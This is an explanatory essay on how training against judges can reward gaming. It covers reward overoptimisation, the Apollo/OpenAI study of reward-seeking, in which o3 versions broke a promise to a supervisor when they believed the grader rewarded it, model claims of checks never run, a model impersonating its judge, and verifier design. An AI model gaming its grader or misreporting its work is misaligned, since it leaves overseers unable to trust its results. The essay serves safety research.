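Unlike selection, training changes the producer. In a typical design, a model writes several answers to the same question and a judge scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average and less likely to write answers like the rest. The process repeats many times with new questions.

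The training algorithm uses only the judge's score, not the reason for it. One draft may score well because its analysis is sound, and another because it mentions robustness checks that the model never ran. Training reinforces both, so the model can learn to make such false claims without intending to deceive.

Suppose that 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are right and pass 90% of the time, while 949 are wrong in ordinary ways and pass 10% of the time. The remaining answer is also wrong but always passes because it contains a trick, such as a fake note of approval. After each round, the model learns to write each type of answer in proportion to how often it passed.

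| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% |
| 4 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 91% |
| 40 | 42% | 96% |
| 60 | 8% | 99% |

The judge is very useful for the first four rounds. After that, the trick slowly displaces correct work because it passes slightly more often. If the judge never rejected correct work, the trick would stay rare. The pass rate rises throughout, so a laboratory that watched only that number would see no reason to stop.

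The calculation overstates how many ordinary wrong answers training would remove, because it assumes that they pass the judge at random. In practice, a wrong answer that has passed once is likely to pass again.

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a judge that developers train to give numerical scores. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones on its labels, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and chose the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the curve

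true score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at d = α / β. Larger reward models reached higher peaks. Kenton and colleagues later saw a drastic version of the fall in mathematics training, when their model learned to impersonate its judge.

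A rising reward is weak evidence that training has worked. *SciLENS* (2026) describes an agent trained to find and summarise scientific evidence, with rewards based on rubrics (lists of specific grading criteria). Over 1,200 training steps, the reward rose steeply and then levelled off near 80. *SciLENS* treats this rise, along with changes in how often the agent used its tools, as a sign that the agent's work became more thorough. But the reward would also rise if the agent had learned to satisfy the rubrics without doing better science. Only an outside check, such as grading by experts, can show which of these happened.

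### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the calculation, the trick spreads because it happens to work. A capable model could also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves as its developers want whenever the grader rewards what they want.

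The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the developers want the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If the behaviour of the two copies follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking:

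gap = rate when the grader rewards the behaviour − rate when the developers want it.

A model might infer that its developers share the grader's preference, so describing only that preference would not have been enough. Stating it in the prompt would also have been a poor test, because models sometimes recognise such prompts as evaluations. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the developers. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

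They then tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The later version broke it 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

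The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

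Training in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, also made a model more sensitive to its grader. The average gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that had this training.

The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, so these results don't describe the model OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others, and Højmark and colleagues tested coding, not science. But if an AI scientist developed the same tendency, it might report a failed control experiment only when it expected a reviewer to look for one. More training against the same reviewer might not help, since a model that correctly predicts the reviewer's verdict already gets the full reward.

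Training would favour such a general strategy over many small habits because working out what the grader rewards can raise the score in every type of task, while a habit such as adding a certain kind of table may raise it in only one. If training covers 100 types of task equally, all of the training reinforces the general strategy, but only 1% reinforces the habit.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, makes this argument precise with a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency increases the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

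*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops the idea into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. This is awkward for developers of AI scientists, because a system that works in many fields needs varied training. The prediction is about what training selects for, so judges that reward fewer bad answers could still reduce the harm.

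### Keeping the judge sound during training

A developer can try to improve the judge as the producer improves. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

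A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it listed. The researchers had experts rate the verifier's analyses and used these ratings to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed flaws are real. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis with invented flaws earned little even if its score was right. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier was trained to raise that rating, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the meta-verifier.

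When the proof-writing model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward so that 76% depended on the verifier's score for the proof and 24% on the quality of the model's own assessment. The model gets nothing for a worthless proof if it calls the proof perfect, but up to 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails. It gets 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment, so it gains more from fixing a mistake than from admitting one.

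As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for the verifier to catch, and labelling the proofs by hand took longer. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the flaws it reported. A proof received a low score if enough analyses confirmed a flaw, and counted as correct if no attempt found a real one. The remaining proofs were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

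Experts also graded the finished model's contest proofs, providing a check independent of the verifier. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a contest problem had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks.

If the verifier misses a flaw every time it checks a proof, the automatic procedure labels that proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept others like it. Experts can catch this by checking proofs at random, but only if they include proofs on which all the automatic checks agreed. Prover-verifier training avoids the problem by using questions with known answers, which new research doesn't have.

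Rubrics are another way to strengthen a judge. With a rubric, a judge might check whether a research plan includes a control for a particular confounder, instead of whether the plan is good overall. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a model to extract research goals and matching criteria from published papers. They trained another model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of that model from before training as the judge. Only the judge had the criteria, which gave it an advantage over the producer even though the two started out equally capable. For machine-learning goals, human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70% of the time.

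This is better evidence than a rising reward because people outside the training loop made the comparison. But they compared plans, not the results of carrying them out. A rubric also covers only the problems its author thought of. In the wetland study, the agent ran null controls, so it would have met a criterion requiring them. The judge would have needed another criterion to check whether the abstract agreed with the controls' results.

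Without such outside information, training on a model's own verdicts can fail abruptly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its other attempts at the same question had given. Accuracy improved at first without an answer key, because the most common answer is often right, but it suddenly collapsed with prolonged training. The reward measures consistency, so a model can earn it in full by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

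### When researchers and reviewers adapt to each other

People can adapt to a judge too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a mathematical model of how authors and reviewers might change their habits in response to each other, with or without AI tools. In the model, authors either do exploratory research or write papers designed for acceptance, which take less work to produce. Reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on quick signals of quality, such as polished presentation or an automated score.

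Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are quick. With the illustrative numbers that Liu and colleagues chose, the advantages of the two shortcuts are

author's advantage = −0.1 + 0.4y,
reviewer's advantage = −0.2 + 0.4x.

The first equation comes from acceptance rates and costs. Careful reviewers accept 45% of papers written for acceptance and 65% of exploratory ones, while quick reviewers accept 65% and 45%. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. A paper written for acceptance costs 0.1 to produce, and an exploratory one costs 0.2. If all reviews are careful, the average payoff is 0.35 for writing for acceptance and 0.45 for exploration. If all are quick, the payoffs are 0.55 and 0.25. Writing for acceptance becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of reviews are quick.

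The second equation is based on the assumption that papers written for acceptance increase reviewers' workload, so quick reviewing saves more time as these papers spread. Quick reviewing has a higher payoff than the alternative once more than half of authors write for acceptance. Each habit becomes more common whenever its payoff is higher than the alternative's.

The model has two stable outcomes. If both shares start below their thresholds, the community settles on careful review and exploratory research. If both start above, it settles on quick review and papers written for acceptance. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which group changes faster. When both groups adapted at the same rate, only 532 of the 1,681 starting points that Liu and colleagues tested led to careful review.

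In both outcomes, 65% of submissions are accepted, so publication counts would not show the difference. If a paper written for acceptance has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the second outcome produces 40% less value per submission. The 0.6 is an assumption, and if the ratio were 1.2 instead, the same change in habits would be an improvement.

Small reforms fail once the second outcome is established, because neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing alone. An institution could reverse it through audits only by arranging careful, separately funded reviews for more than 75% of submissions. It could also reward careful reviewers, and a temporary reward can be enough if it lasts until careful review and exploration sustain each other. Faster production makes recovery harder. If authors can write two papers for acceptance in the time one exploratory paper takes, writing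 for acceptance yields 0.70 even when every review is careful, compared with 0.45 for exploration, so the good outcome is no longer stable.

Researchers have observed several parts of this cycle, and their findings support the assumption that quick, automated review favours papers written for acceptance. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which AI review systems accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers with no real experiments. Some reviewers in the test raised integrity concerns but still scored the papers high enough for acceptance. Other studies they cite found that rewriting a paper without changing its content can change its AI review score. In a sample of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select more novel ones, but GPT-4o was not.

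Some evidence also suggests that careful review would catch more. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah in which an auditor's accuracy at detecting hidden flaws rose from 53.7% with the manuscript alone to 81.5% with the artefacts.

Whether heavier workloads lead to careless reviewing is less certain. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews in 2026, and earlier studies found signs of AI-written text in conference reviews. But this evidence doesn't show that heavier workloads made reviewers check less carefully, or that authors then gave up exploratory work. Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning about a possible mechanism, not a forecast, and they cite no example of a research community that has gone through the full cycle or recovered from it.
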